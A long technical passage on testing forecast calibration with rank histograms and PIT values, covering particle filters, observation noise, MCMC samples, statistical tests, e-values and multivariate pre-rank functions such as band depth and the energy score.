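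To check the filter, an evaluator must rank each observation within the cloud from step 1, which has not yet used that observation. Steps 2 and 3 pull the particles towards the observation, so ranking it in the later cloud would break the "no peeping" rule.

The particles are also states, while the outcome is an observation with measurement noise. The evaluator has to add that noise to the particles before ranking. For example, suppose that the filter correctly predicts a true temperature with mean 15 °C and variance 1, and that the thermometer's error has variance 1 too, with normal distributions throughout. Readings then have variance 2. With a large number of particles:

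| Compare the reading with | Readings in the lowest tenth |
|---|---|
| Predicted particles plus thermometer noise | 10% |
| Predicted particles without noise | 18% |
| Particles updated with the reading, plus noise | 1.3% |

The same perfect filter appears calibrated, too narrow or much too wide, depending on which cloud the evaluator uses.

Some filters resample only occasionally, so particles carry unequal weights into the next prediction. Suppose three particles predict 14, 15 and 16 °C with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Two thirds of the particles are at 15 °C or above, but the filter gives this range a probability of only 0.2. Ranking the outcome among the raw particles would ignore the weights. The evaluator can instead draw particles at random, using their weights as probabilities, and rank the outcome among the draws.

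### Ranking a real observation among fictitious ones

*Adapting the Number of Particles in Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (Elvira, Míguez and Djurić, 2015) turns these requirements into a check that runs while the filter is working. Before each update, the algorithm picks a particle at random from the predicted cloud and simulates an observation from it, including noise. It repeats this K times and counts how many of the K fictitious observations are smaller than the real one. If the predictive distribution is right, the real and fictitious observations are independent draws from it, so the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K.

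The counts are also independent over time, so the next count is uniform whatever happened earlier. Uniformity and independence can each be tested. When a filter loses track of the state, it often makes errors in the same direction several times in a row, so successive counts become correlated.

The algorithm collects the counts over a window of W observations and runs a chi-squared test, which compares how often each count occurred with the expected W/(K + 1) times. A low p-value means the counts are further from uniform than chance would usually make them. The algorithm doubles the number of particles if the p-value is below a lower threshold and halves it if the p-value is above an upper threshold. Otherwise it leaves the number of particles unchanged.

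Elvira and colleagues tried this on a noisy version of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, and observed one of its three variables. They used K = 7 and W = 20. A filter with a fixed 32,768 particles had a mean squared error of 1.519 and took 6,201 seconds. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, the adaptive filter used 8,729 particles on average and took 1,532 seconds, with almost the same error, 1.529. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, it used 451 particles and took 67 seconds, but its error rose to 4.65.

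The thresholds have this effect because p-values are roughly uniform when a filter is perfect. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, a perfect filter would double its particles after about 20% of windows and halve them after about 40%. The number of particles therefore tends to fall until the ranks become bad enough to stop the decline. The thresholds set a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and the filter does not become adequate at any particular number of particles.

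A later paper by the same researchers shows how much error the test can miss. Elvira, Miguez and Djurić (2021), in *On the performance of particle filters with adaptive number of particles*, ran the Lorenz example with fixed numbers of particles:

| Particles | Mean squared error | Average p-value | Correlation of successive counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 105.63 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 15.69 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
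| 256 | 2.90 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 1.55 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 16,384 | 1.52 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The test easily detects a filter that has lost track of the state. But the filter with 256 particles has nearly the same average p-value as the largest one, despite having almost twice the error. A window of 20 observations gives only 2.5 expected cases for each of the eight possible counts, which is too few to tell moderate errors from chance. In another example, the adaptive filter settled on about 250 particles with a window of 50 and about 430 with a window of 200, because longer windows detect smaller errors, though they also make the filter slower to react.

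The researchers compared the two tests on two versions of another model with different noise levels. The correlation was more sensitive to having too few particles in one version, and the uniformity test was more sensitive in the other.

### What uniform counts imply about the filter

A converse result in the 2021 paper by Elvira and colleagues shows what follows if the counts are exactly uniform. Let B be the PIT of the real observation under the filter's predictive distribution. Given B, each fictitious observation is smaller than the real one with probability B, so all K are smaller with probability Bᴷ. Averaging over observations, and using the fact that the count K has probability 1/(K + 1),

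E[Bᴷ] = 1/(K + 1).

The count K - 1 has the same probability, so K(E[Bᴷ⁻¹] - E[Bᴷ]) = 1/(K + 1), which gives E[Bᴷ⁻¹] = 1/K. Repeating this for lower counts gives E[Bⁿ] = 1/(n + 1) for every n up to K. These are the moments of a uniform distribution, so if the counts are uniform with K fictitious observations, the first K moments of the PIT are correct.

With K = 1, the counts are uniform if the average PIT is 1/2, which a forecast of any width can achieve. With K = 2, the variance of the PIT must also be 1/12, so an unbiased forecast that is too narrow no longer passes. If the counts are uniform for every K, the PIT distribution is uniform, and for a single time step the predictive distribution must be the true one. In practice, each time step gives only one count, so the evaluator pools many steps. Opposite errors at different times can then cancel, as they did for the unfocused forecaster.

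Predictions of the hidden state may still be wrong when the moments match, because the moments are those of the observation's PIT. One of the paper's test models observes x²/20 plus noise, where x is the state. Reversing the sign of every predicted particle would not change the distribution of the fictitious observations, so the counts at that step could not reveal the mistake.

Some models don't need fictitious observations. If the measurement noise is normal, each particle predicts a normal distribution for the observation, and averaging the CDFs of these distributions at the observed value y gives the PIT directly. Elvira and colleagues found that a test based on this value works but is sensitive to prediction errors, so the adaptive filter used more computing time.

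### Too few particles or a wrong model

The check compares the real observations with the filter's simulated ones. They can differ because the particles approximate the model's predictions poorly or because the model is wrong. The 2015 paper assumes that the model is correct, so it treats every failure as a sign of too few particles. In earlier work, the same researchers used similar statistics to question the model itself.

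Running the filter again with many more particles helps separate the two explanations. If the ranks become uniform, the first cloud was too small. If the histogram keeps its shape, the likely cause is the model, including its assumed measurement noise. The adaptive algorithm cannot make this distinction by itself. If the model is badly wrong, the algorithm will tend to keep doubling the number of particles until it reaches the maximum, with little improvement in the ranks.

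### Observation error outside particle filters

Measurement noise causes the same problem in weather forecasting, because ensemble members are simulated states of the atmosphere, while measurements from buoys and balloons contain errors. Hamill warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that ignoring these errors can make the histogram misleading.

*Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability* (Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues, 2002) measured how observation error changes the rank histogram, using 60,000 simulated forecasts from the Lorenz system. Each forecast had 51 members with the right spread. The histogram was flat when the members were compared with the true state. It became strongly U-shaped when noise was added to the observations, with a standard deviation of 2% of the average size of the forecast quantity.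 Adding the same noise to the members made it flat again. The U shape caused by observation error looked very similar to that of an ensemble whose initial spread was four times too small.

They found the same effect in nearly three years of ocean wave forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A calibrated ensemble of 51 members should leave 2/52, or 3.8%, of observations outside its range. For forecasts three days ahead, more than 25% of buoy observations fell outside the range. After they added an estimate of the buoys' errors to the members, the figure dropped below 10%. The remaining excess could mean that the ensemble was too narrow or that they had underestimated the buoys' errors.

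Observation error matters most when forecasts are sharp. If the forecast and the observation error have equal standard deviations, as in the thermometer example, 18% of observations fall in the lowest tenth of a cloud that is calibrated for the true value but leaves out observation error. If the forecast's standard deviation is three times as large as the error's, the figure is 11%. Short-range forecasts tend to be the sharpest, so they are the most likely to look overconfident because of observation error.

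The correction depends on a good estimate of the noise. Saetra and colleagues added noise to an ensemble that was too narrow, even though the observations were perfect, and the histogram had high ends and a hump in the middle. Noise can also dominate the forecast. In one of their experiments, all members and observations were the same number plus random noise, and the histogram was almost flat although the forecasts had no skill.

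### Autocorrelated samples from a Markov chain

Markov chain Monte Carlo can cause another false alarm. Each sample starts from the previous one, so successive samples are often close together or identical. If an evaluator takes 20 successive samples, they are more closely related to each other than to the outcome, so the samples and the outcome are not exchangeable. Even if the chain is sampling from the right distribution, those 20 samples cover only part of it, and the outcome falls outside their range too often.

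In an extreme case, the 20 samples consist of four independent values, each repeated five times. The outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the five intervals separated by these values. It is below all samples 20% of the time and above all of them another 20%, instead of 4.8% each. The other 60% of outcomes land on ranks 6, 11 and 16. If the samples come from a chain that moves in small steps, the spikes at these ranks blur, and the histogram looks like the U-shaped one produced by an ensemble that is too narrow.

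The usual remedy is thinning, or keeping only samples far enough apart in the chain to be nearly independent. If the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.9 and decays geometrically with distance, samples 50 steps apart have a correlation of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Keeping every 50th sample from a run of 1,000 leaves 20. Taking one sample from each of 20 independent chains also works, provided that each chain has run long enough for its starting point to have almost no effect on the sample.

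Correlation between cases, by contrast, leaves the expected histogram flat if every cloud is calibrated. But when neighbouring days have similar ranks, any particular histogram will be more uneven than one from the same number of independent days.

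## When is an uneven histogram evidence of miscalibration?

If a forecast is calibrated, every rank is equally likely, but chance still makes the histogram of a finite number of cases uneven. With nine samples per forecast and 100 cases, each of the ten ranks receives 10 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Even when the forecasts are calibrated, the fullest rank will typically hold about 15 cases and the emptiest 5 or 6.

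In *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (Heinrich, 2020), more than 15 statisticians labelled 432 histograms as uniform or not. Four in five of their decisions matched a simple rule: a histogram is not uniform if its bars, scaled to average 1, have a mean squared deviation from 1 above 0.1. With 100 cases and more than nine bins, this rule rejects a perfect forecast over a third of the time. Lowering that risk to 5% would require using no more than five bins.

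### The chi-square test and the number of bins

The chi-square test lets the evaluator choose the rate of false rejections in advance. The evaluator computes (observed - expected)²/expected for each bin and adds up the results. With ten bins and a perfectly calibrated forecast, the total exceeds 16.9 in about 5% of samples, so a larger total counts as evidence of miscalibration.

Heinrich recommends merging ranks for plots but not for tests, because merging discards information and generally reduces power, the probability of detecting a real error. This depends on the error. Suppose there are 20 samples and 210 cases, so each of the 21 ranks should receive 10. The usual approximation for the chi-square test gives these powers at the 5% level:

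| Error | 21 separate ranks | 3 bins of 7 ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Rank probabilities rise steadily, from about 2/3 to 4/3 of their correct value | 30% | 65% |
| The lowest rank is twice as likely as it should be, the others equally likely | 42% | 14% |

Three bins capture most of a smooth slope and add much less noise than 21 bins, but they dilute an excess in a single rank. Two bins are too few for most purposes because they can't reveal samples that are spread too narrowly or too widely.

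### Tests on the cumulative curve

Other tests avoid bins by using the empirical CDF, the share of PIT values at or below each point z. For a calibrated forecast, this curve should stay close to the diagonal. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects calibration at the 5% level if the curve's largest distance from the diagonal exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of cases.

This test is good at detecting bias, which moves the middle of the curve, but weak at detecting miscalibration in the tails. With 1,000 cases, the threshold is a gap of 0.043. About 10 PIT values should fall below 0.01, and 20 would be very unlikely by chance, but the gap at 0.01 reaches the threshold only when about 53 values fall below it.

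Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, draw a band around the diagonal that is narrower in the tails. If the forecast is calibrated, the number of values at or below z follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability z. A 95% interval at each z would be too narrow as a band, because the curve has many chances to leave it. They therefore widen the intervals as follows:

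1. Simulate many sets of n uniform values.
2. For each set, find the point where the curve is most surprising, meaning that its binomial tail probability is smallest.
3. Choose the level that only 5% of the sets fall below, and use it for the interval at every z.

About 95% of calibrated forecasts stay inside the band along its whole length. In one example, a sample of 250 values passed a histogram check with 20 bins, failed one with 50, and stayed inside the band. The histograms used a separate 95% interval for each bin, so it is normal for one or two of 50 bins to fall outside their intervals even for a calibrated forecast.

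With 100 values, the band detected two of three families of errors about as well as specialised tests did. It was weaker when the values clustered moderately towards 1/2, as they do when forecasts are too wide.

### Why small clouds need a discrete test

The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes continuous values, but ranks are discrete. With clouds of nine samples, dividing each rank by 10 gives values of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. No value is below 0.1, so the empirical CDF stays at 0 until that point, while the uniform CDF rises to 0.1. The largest gap between them is therefore at least 0.1, however good the forecast. Once there are about 185 cases, the threshold 1.36/√n falls below 0.1 and the test rejects every perfect forecast.

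The problem already appears with 100 cases, where the threshold is 0.136. If 46 or fewer outcomes have ranks 1 to 5, the gap just below 0.6 is at least 0.6 − 0.46 = 0.14, so the test rejects. It rejects 24% of perfect forecasts for this reason alone.

With M samples, the smallest possible gap is 1/(M + 1), so the test is certain to reject once there are about 1.84(M + 1)² cases. That is about 810 cases for 20 samples and 18,400 for 99.

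One remedy is to compare the curves only at the values that the scaled ranks can take, where a calibrated cloud matches the diagonal on average. Säilynoja and colleagues do this for their band. Another is to randomise each rank r, as for a PIT with jumps, using a random number U between 0 and 1:

(r - 1 + U)/(M + 1).

If the ranks are uniform, these values are continuous and uniform, so the ordinary test applies. Heinrich uses the same formula to draw histograms with any number of bins. The chi-square test on the ranks themselves needs no correction if each rank has enough expected cases.

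### Cases that depend on each other

All these tests also assume that the cases are independent. Daily forecasts for three days ahead violate this assumption even when they are calibrated. For example, an unexpected storm on Wednesday can make Monday's forecast for Thursday and Tuesday's forecast for Friday miss in the same direction, because the forecaster issued both before it arrived.

In an extreme case, every rank occurs three times in a row. Tripling all the counts triples the chi-square total, and with ten ranks the 5% test then rejects about 78% of perfect forecasts. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) confirms that the ordinary test rejects too often when ranks are correlated, and that a version accounting for the correlation works. An evaluator can also test every third day separately, but each test then has fewer cases.

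Neighbouring places cause the same problem. Allen and colleagues pooled about 1.1 million ranks into one histogram, from wind forecasts at 1,056 grid points on 1,045 dates. A windy day affects much of the map at once, so these ranks contain far less information than 1.1 million independent ones. The histogram still usefully describes the errors, but a standard test would greatly overstate the evidence of miscalibration.

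### Leave-one-out checks

Dependence can also make a test reject too rarely. To check a Bayesian model, statisticians often leave out each observation in turn, fit the model to the rest and compute the PIT of the observation left out. The PIT values are dependent because each observation helps determine the predictions for all the others.

Suppose the model is a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The prediction for each observation is centred on the average of the others, so the PIT exceeds 1/2 exactly when the observation exceeds the overall average. Observations tend to balance around their own average, so with 100 of them, the share above it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 5 for independent values. The histogram is therefore too regular, and a standard test will make fewer false rejections but also miss real errors.

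*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* shows that the covariance between two such values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that the dependence is stronger in models with many effective parameters relative to the amount of data. It concludes that the dependence eventually vanishes. But the number of pairs grows roughly as n², so the combined effect of their covariances need not vanish. In the normal example, the standard deviation stays at about 60% of what it would be if the values were independent, however many observations there are.

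The paper proposes three tests that compute a p-value for each point and then combine these p-values. The first, POT-C, sorts the n PIT values and compares the i-th smallest with the Beta(i, n + 1 - i) distribution it would have if the values were independent and uniform. The second, PRIT-C, is a version for ranks and uses binomial counts. The third, PIET-C, applies an inverse CDF to each PIT value u and then applies the CDF to the result. These steps cancel, so the p-value is 2 min(u, 1 - u), which is small when the outcome is far out in either tail.

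To combine the p-values, the tests average a transformation of them:

T = (1/n) Σ tan((0.5 - pᵢ)π).

If a p-value is uniform, its term follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that a few extreme terms dominate the average, T. Correlation between the terms has little effect on the probability of a very large T, so we can use the Cauchy distribution to convert T into one overall p-value. For example, if one of 250 p-values is 0.0001 and the others contribute almost nothing, T is about 12.7 and the overall p-value is 0.025.

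The researchers simulated data in 50 groups and fitted a suitable model with a flexible curve. A 5% test should reject 5% of the time, but the actual rates were:

| Observations | Components in the curve | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | POT-C | PIET-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 48 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 6 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| 750 | 12 | 0.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% |

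To measure power, the paper fitted a normal model to 50 groups of five observations from other distributions. PIET-C was much better than its competitors at detecting heavy-tailed data, and the new tests also did well on skewed data. When the data had lighter tails than the model, all the tests did poorly and the power of the new ones fell to almost zero. PIET-C fails here because outcomes near the centre of their predictions have p-values near 1, which contribute large negative terms to T. The paper recommends POT-C as the default and PIET-C for errors in the tails.

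### Testing while the data arrive

A weather service sees new outcomes every day and may want to stop testing as soon as a forecast looks wrong. Ordinary p-values aren't valid in that case, because they assume that the number of cases was fixed in advance. Someone who repeats a 5% test after every new case will eventually reject even a perfectly calibrated forecast.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, solve this problem with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative random number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecast is calibrated, so a large one is evidence against calibration. For ranks, the evaluator chooses probabilities q(r) for a suspected kind of miscalibration before seeing the outcome, and then computes

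E = (M + 1)q(r)

for the rank r that occurs. If all ranks are equally likely, the expected value of E is the sum of the q(r), which is 1.

This works like a bet. Suppose there are nine samples and the evaluator suspects the cloud is too narrow. She puts 20% of her money on each of the two extreme ranks and 7.5% on each of the other eight, and the winning rank pays ten times what she put on it. An extreme rank doubles her money, and any other rank leaves her with three quarters of it. If the cloud is calibrated, extreme ranks occur 20% of the time and on average her money stays the same, since 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

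She reinvests everything each day, which multiplies the e-values together. If extreme ranks really occur 40% of the time, her money typically grows by about 11% a day and turns 1 unit into 20 in about 29 days.

She may stop whenever she likes because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable on average. If she starts with 1 unit and plans to stop on reaching 20, her expected money is still at most 1, so the probability that she ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. In general, for a false-rejection rate alpha, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. This result is called Ville's inequality.

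The evaluator can also update the q(r) from past ranks, as long as she sets them before the next outcome. In simulations with up to 360 cases, Arnold and colleagues found that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was better at detecting bias, while e-values for PIT values were better at detecting wrong spread. E-values lost power if the evaluator looked only at the final product. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) proposes thresholds less conservative than 1/alpha to recover some power.

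The running product can also reveal errors that cancel in the full histogram. Arnold and colleagues tested one-day-ahead forecasts of wind gusts in Schwerin, Germany, from 2009 to early 2014. The final histogram looked almost flat and the final product was close to zero, although the product had exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias then changed direction, so bets based on the earlier errors started to lose. A falling product doesn't show that a forecast has become calibrated.

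Forecasts made h > 1 steps ahead overlap, so the simple product is no longer valid. The evaluator can instead split the cases into h interleaved sequences, multiply within each and average the products. Allen and colleagues give the threshold for this average as e ln(h)/alpha, where e is 2.718. At the 5% level and five steps ahead, the threshold is about 88 instead of 20. Another option is to shrink the running product to allow for outcomes that are still unknown, but this severely reduces power, according to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026).

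### Many tests and very large samples

Arnold and colleagues' case study covers 22 stations, three weather variables and three lead times, or 198 combinations. If every forecast were calibrated, 198 tests at the 5% level could still produce about ten false rejections. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides alpha by the number of tests. For one-day-ahead e-values, this raises the threshold from 20 to 3,960. The Schwerin result is the most striking of many, but it is still well above the corrected threshold.

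With a very large sample, a test can detect errors too small to matter. Suppose a temperature forecast has the correct standard deviation of 2 °C but is slightly biased. With 100 cases, the bias must be about 0.7 °C before the gap it is expected to cause reaches the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold. With a million independent cases, a bias of about 0.007 °C is enough, and hardly any user would notice it.

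Dividing the chi-square total by the number of cases gives the average squared deviation that Heinrich used, which measures how uneven the histogram is. With ten bins and 10,000 cases, the test rejects when this average exceeds 0.0017, far below the 0.1 at which the statisticians typically rejected a histogram. But predictions can have an important error even when their histogram looks flat enough. In the temperature example, an average of 0.1 corresponds to a bias of about 0.6 °C, which could matter to a farmer deciding whether to protect a crop from frost.

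## How are clouds of vectors, maps or trajectories checked?

Many forecasts cover several quantities at once, such as the wind across a map or the temperature over the next three days. Each sample in the cloud is a whole map or trajectory. An evaluator could draw one rank histogram per coordinate, but these histograms don't show how the coordinates vary together.

### Why checking each coordinate is not enough

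Suppose two quantities each follow N(0,1) and have a correlation of 0.8, but the forecaster treats them as independent. Each forecast is correct on its own, so both rank histograms are flat. For the sum, the forecaster expects a variance of 2 and issues the 90% interval from -2.33 to 2.33. The true variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, so this interval contains the sum only 78% of the time. The forecaster issues the same interval for the difference, but the true variance there is 0.4, so the interval contains the difference 99.98% of the time.

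Much weaker correlations can have a similar effect when there are many coordinates. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, forecast weekly counts of four diseases in the 47 prefectures of Japan, using a model that treats the prefectures as independent given the past. The forecasts for individual prefectures were close to calibrated. For one-week-ahead forecasts of syphilis, the CDF of the randomised PIT was never more than 0.011 from the diagonal. But the 95% intervals for the national totals covered only 83% of weeks for syphilis, 86% for a type of *E. coli* infection, 81% for legionellosis and 92% for amebiasis.

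One cause was holidays, when reporting falls in every prefecture at once. The syphilis interval covered 41% of the weeks with major holidays and 87% of the others. The other cause was that forecast errors in different prefectures were correlated, though the average correlation was only 0.01 to 0.03. If all 47 errors had the same variance and every pair had a correlation of 0.02, the variance of their total would be 1 + 46 × 0.02 = 1.92 times its value under the model's assumption of independence. Huang found factors between 1.3 and 3.2 outside holiday weeks. Widening the national intervals by a factor estimated from earlier weeks raised their coverage to 92–96%.

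### Reducing each vector to one number

To rank vectors, the evaluator needs a pre-rank function, which turns each vector into one number. The evaluator applies this function to the outcome and to each of the M samples, then ranks the resulting numbers the same way as for a single quantity.

In the example with correlation 0.8, the sum of the two quantities would work as a pre-rank function. With a large cloud, 17% of outcomes would fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks and another 17% in the highest.

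A vector's pre-rank may also depend on the other vectors. ρ(x₀; x₁, ..., x_M) is the pre-rank of x₀ when the others are x₁ to x_M. Allen and colleagues require that ρ not depend on the order of the others. For a sample, the others must include the outcome y, so that all M + 1 vectors are treated the same way. The pre-rank of the first sample, for example, is ρ(x₁; y, x₂, ..., x_M). If the vectors are exchangeable, so are their pre-ranks, and each rank has probability 1/(M + 1).

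Rules that ignore the other vectors, such as the sum, meet this condition automatically. Allen and colleagues call them simple pre-rank functions and prove that an auto-calibrated forecast passes with all of them. So a clear failure with one function is enough to reject auto-calibration, but passing with several does not establish it.

Sums and distances also depend on units. If one coordinate is pressure in pascals and another is speed in metres per second, the pressure will dominate the result. The evaluator can rescale the coordinates first. The symmetry condition still holds if the scaling is computed from past data or from the outcome and samples together.

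### One small cloud ranked in two ways

Suppose four samples predict the morning and afternoon temperatures, and a cold front then arrives at midday. One pre-rank function averages a vector's ranks in the two coordinates. Another, band depth, measures how central the vector is. It computes (5 - r)(r - 1) for each coordinate, where r is the coordinate's rank among the five values (the four samples and the observation), and averages the results. The product is 4 for the middle rank and 0 for the lowest and highest.

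| Vector | Morning, afternoon (°C) | Ranks | Average rank | Band depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 8, 15 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sample B | 9, 17 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Sample C | 11, 18 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Sample D | 12, 20 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Outcome | 13, 14 | 5, 1 | 3 | 0 |

The outcome looks ordinary by average rank, where it is third of five, but it ranks lowest by band depth because it is extreme in both coordinates. If days like this were common, the outcomes would cluster in the middle of the average-rank histogram and at the left end of the band-depth histogram.

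### What the main pre-rank functions miss

The table lists the main choices for a vector x with coordinates x₁ to x_d. The rank of xⱼ among the M + 1 values of that coordinate is rⱼ, and sums run over the coordinates.

| Pre-rank | Formula or rule | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate rank | number of vectors, including x, that are at most x in every coordinate | most errors in high dimensions |
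| Average rank | (1/d) Σ rⱼ | errors that cancel between coordinates |
| Band depth | (1/d) Σ (M + 1 - rⱼ)(rⱼ - 1) | direction of a bias |
| Minimum spanning tree | length of the shortest network joining all the other vectors | direction of a bias, type of error |
| Energy score | average distance from x to the other vectors | direction of a bias, type of error |
| Location | x̄ = (1/d) Σ xⱼ | errors that leave the average unchanged |
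| Scale | s² = (1/d) Σ (xⱼ - x̄)² | a bias shared by all coordinates |
| Dependence at lag h | -γ(h)/s², with γ(h) = Σ (xⱼ - xⱼ₊ₕ)² / (2(d - h)) | a shared bias or a wrong overall variance |

The multivariate rank, which extends the ordinary rank to vectors, stops working as the number of coordinates grows. If the coordinates are independent and the forecasts unbiased, one vector is below another in all d coordinates with probability 1/2ᵈ. With 15 coordinates this is 1 in 32,768. A cloud of 19 samples and its outcome form 380 ordered pairs, so on about 99% of days no vector is below any other. All 20 vectors then have a pre-rank of 1, and the random tie-breaking produces a flat histogram whether or not the forecasts are calibrated.

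Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, simulated samples whose standard deviation was half what it should have been. The multivariate rank histogram was close to uniform, so it missed the error, and larger ensembles did not seem to help. The average rank, band depth and minimum spanning tree all detected the error.

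Average-rank histograms are interpreted like ordinary rank histograms, but correlation errors also change their shape. High and low ranks tend to cancel in the average when coordinates are independent, but not when they are strongly correlated. If the samples have too little correlation, the outcome's average rank is therefore more extreme than theirs, and the histogram is U-shaped. With band depth, the outcome tends towards high ranks if the samples are too wide and low ranks if they are too narrow or biased, so the evaluator can't tell narrowness from bias.

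Leaving an outlying vector out of a minimum spanning tree shortens the tree, because no long link is needed to reach that vector. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that this method was sometimes, but not always, the most sensitive. In one simulation of 15-step trajectories, the true correlation oscillated around the forecast correlation as the time gap grew. The tree's histogram showed this very clearly, but the average-rank histogram was flat because the errors cancelled. When the true correlation instead persisted much longer than the forecast correlation, the average-rank histogram gave the clearest signal and the tree's was almost flat.

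The same researchers checked temperature trajectories for Berlin's Tegel airport, with 12 lead times up to three days ahead and 823 forecast days. They corrected the forecasts separately at each lead time, which left each one nearly calibrated. The average-rank histogram was U-shaped when they drew the errors at different lead times independently, but close to flat when they drew the errors from a joint normal distribution with the observed covariances.

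The energy score is a proper scoring rule that extends the continuous ranked probability score to vectors. For a forecast F and outcome y it is

ES(F, y) = E‖X - y‖ - ½E‖X - X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F and ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. The second term is the same for every y, so only the average distance affects the ranks. In simulations by Allen and colleagues, the energy-score histogram leaned the same way for almost every kind of error. They had compared each vector with the M samples alone, so each sample's average included its distance of zero to itself. With 20 samples this lowers the samples' averages by 5% but leaves the outcome's unchanged. It breaks the symmetry condition, and even a perfect cloud would give a sloping histogram. Their suggested fix is to count the outcome as an extra member of the cloud.

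Allen and colleagues favour the simple summaries of location, scale and dependence in the last three rows of the table. In their simulations with ten coordinates, each summary identified the error it was designed for, but sometimes responded to other errors too. For example, strongly correlated coordinates lie close together, so the scale pre-rank also responds to errors in correlation. Dividing by s² makes the dependence pre-rank less sensitive to scale. With only two coordinates, however, γ(1)/s² always equals 2, so this pre-rank is useless and the scale is a better choice.

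Some correlation errors affect neither the single coordinates nor their average. To detect these, Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*, propose projecting each vector onto the directions in which the forecast varies most. In their simulations, this detected every error they tried, including changes in the correlation structure that the location pre-rank missed. Their algorithm computes the directions from the samples alone, which again breaks the symmetry condition. The samples in a small cloud will usually be more spread out along the cloud's own leading direction than new outcomes are, even if the forecast is perfect. Computing the directions from the samples and the outcome together, or from separate samples, avoids this.

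Laajil and colleagues also trained a neural network with a penalty for uneven PIT values under a chosen pre-rank. The choice of pre-rank determines which errors this training corrects. On six of their 18 datasets, the average gap between the PIT curve and the diagonal fell from 0.061–0.114 to 0.020–0.050. Accuracy did not systematically worsen.

### The copula PIT

The copula PIT of Ziegel and Gneiting amounts to using the joint predictive CDF H as the pre-rank function. The evaluator can estimate it by drawing many vectors from the forecast and computing the share for which H is at most H(y), where y is the observed vector.

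For example, suppose a forecaster treats two quantities as independent, but they always have the same PIT value u. Then H(Y) is u², and its CDF under the forecast is t - t ln t. The copula PIT is below 0.1 when u is below 0.143 and above 0.9 when u is above 0.766. So 14% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth and 23% in the highest, although each quantity is calibrated on its own.

Ziegel and Gneiting compared the copula PIT with the multivariate rank on 4,000 simulated cases with 50 coordinates. Every forecaster had the right distribution for each coordinate, but some had the wrong dependence between coordinates. With clouds of eight samples, ties made this error hard to detect with the multivariate rank. The copula PIT detected it because it used the formula for the forecast distribution, which can distinguish vectors that tie when the evaluator only counts samples.

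In a simulation with two coordinates, the copula PIT responded to errors in either coordinate as well as to errors in their dependence. An uneven histogram is therefore hard to interpret, as Kock, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings*. If every coordinate is calibrated on its own, the copula PIT reflects only errors in the dependence, so they recommend also checking each coordinate separately.

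### Tests based on scores

*Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, by Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, argues that a test based on the copula PIT has little power when there are many coordinates, because H(Y) is then often close to zero for good and bad forecasts alike. (The coordinates in the 50-dimensional simulation were strongly dependent, which may be why the test still worked there.) The paper proposes using a proper scoring rule as the pre-rank function, because such rules respond to every aspect of a forecast.

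With the energy score, the test needs only samples:

1. Draw a reference set of vectors from the forecast.
2. Draw a second set and compute each vector's average distance to the reference set.
3. Record the share of these averages that are at most the outcome's own average distance.

These shares are uniform if the forecast is right. If they cluster near 1, the outcomes are further out than the forecaster expected, so the forecast is overconfident. Using two separate sets avoids zero distances. If the forecast density f is available, the evaluator can instead use the logarithmic score, -log f(y), which amounts to checking the coverage of highest-density regions.

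A simpler version tests only whether the mean difference between the score that occurred and the score expected under the forecast is zero.

Knüppel and colleagues simulated forecasts in which every coordinate follows N(0,1) and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and then changed the truth. With ten coordinates and 200 cases, the tests rejected this often at the 5% level:

| True distribution | Average rank | Energy score, ranks | Energy score, mean | Log score, ranks |
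|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1.21 | 11% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Correlation 0.4 | 47% | 58% | 8% | 97% |
| Heavier tails, same variance and correlation | 14% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

The advantage of the score-based rank tests over the average rank depends on the number of coordinates. With two coordinates, the average rank detected the wrong correlation 11% of the time, the energy score 7% and the log score 8%. With 50 coordinates, both score-based tests detected it every time and the average rank 61% of the time.

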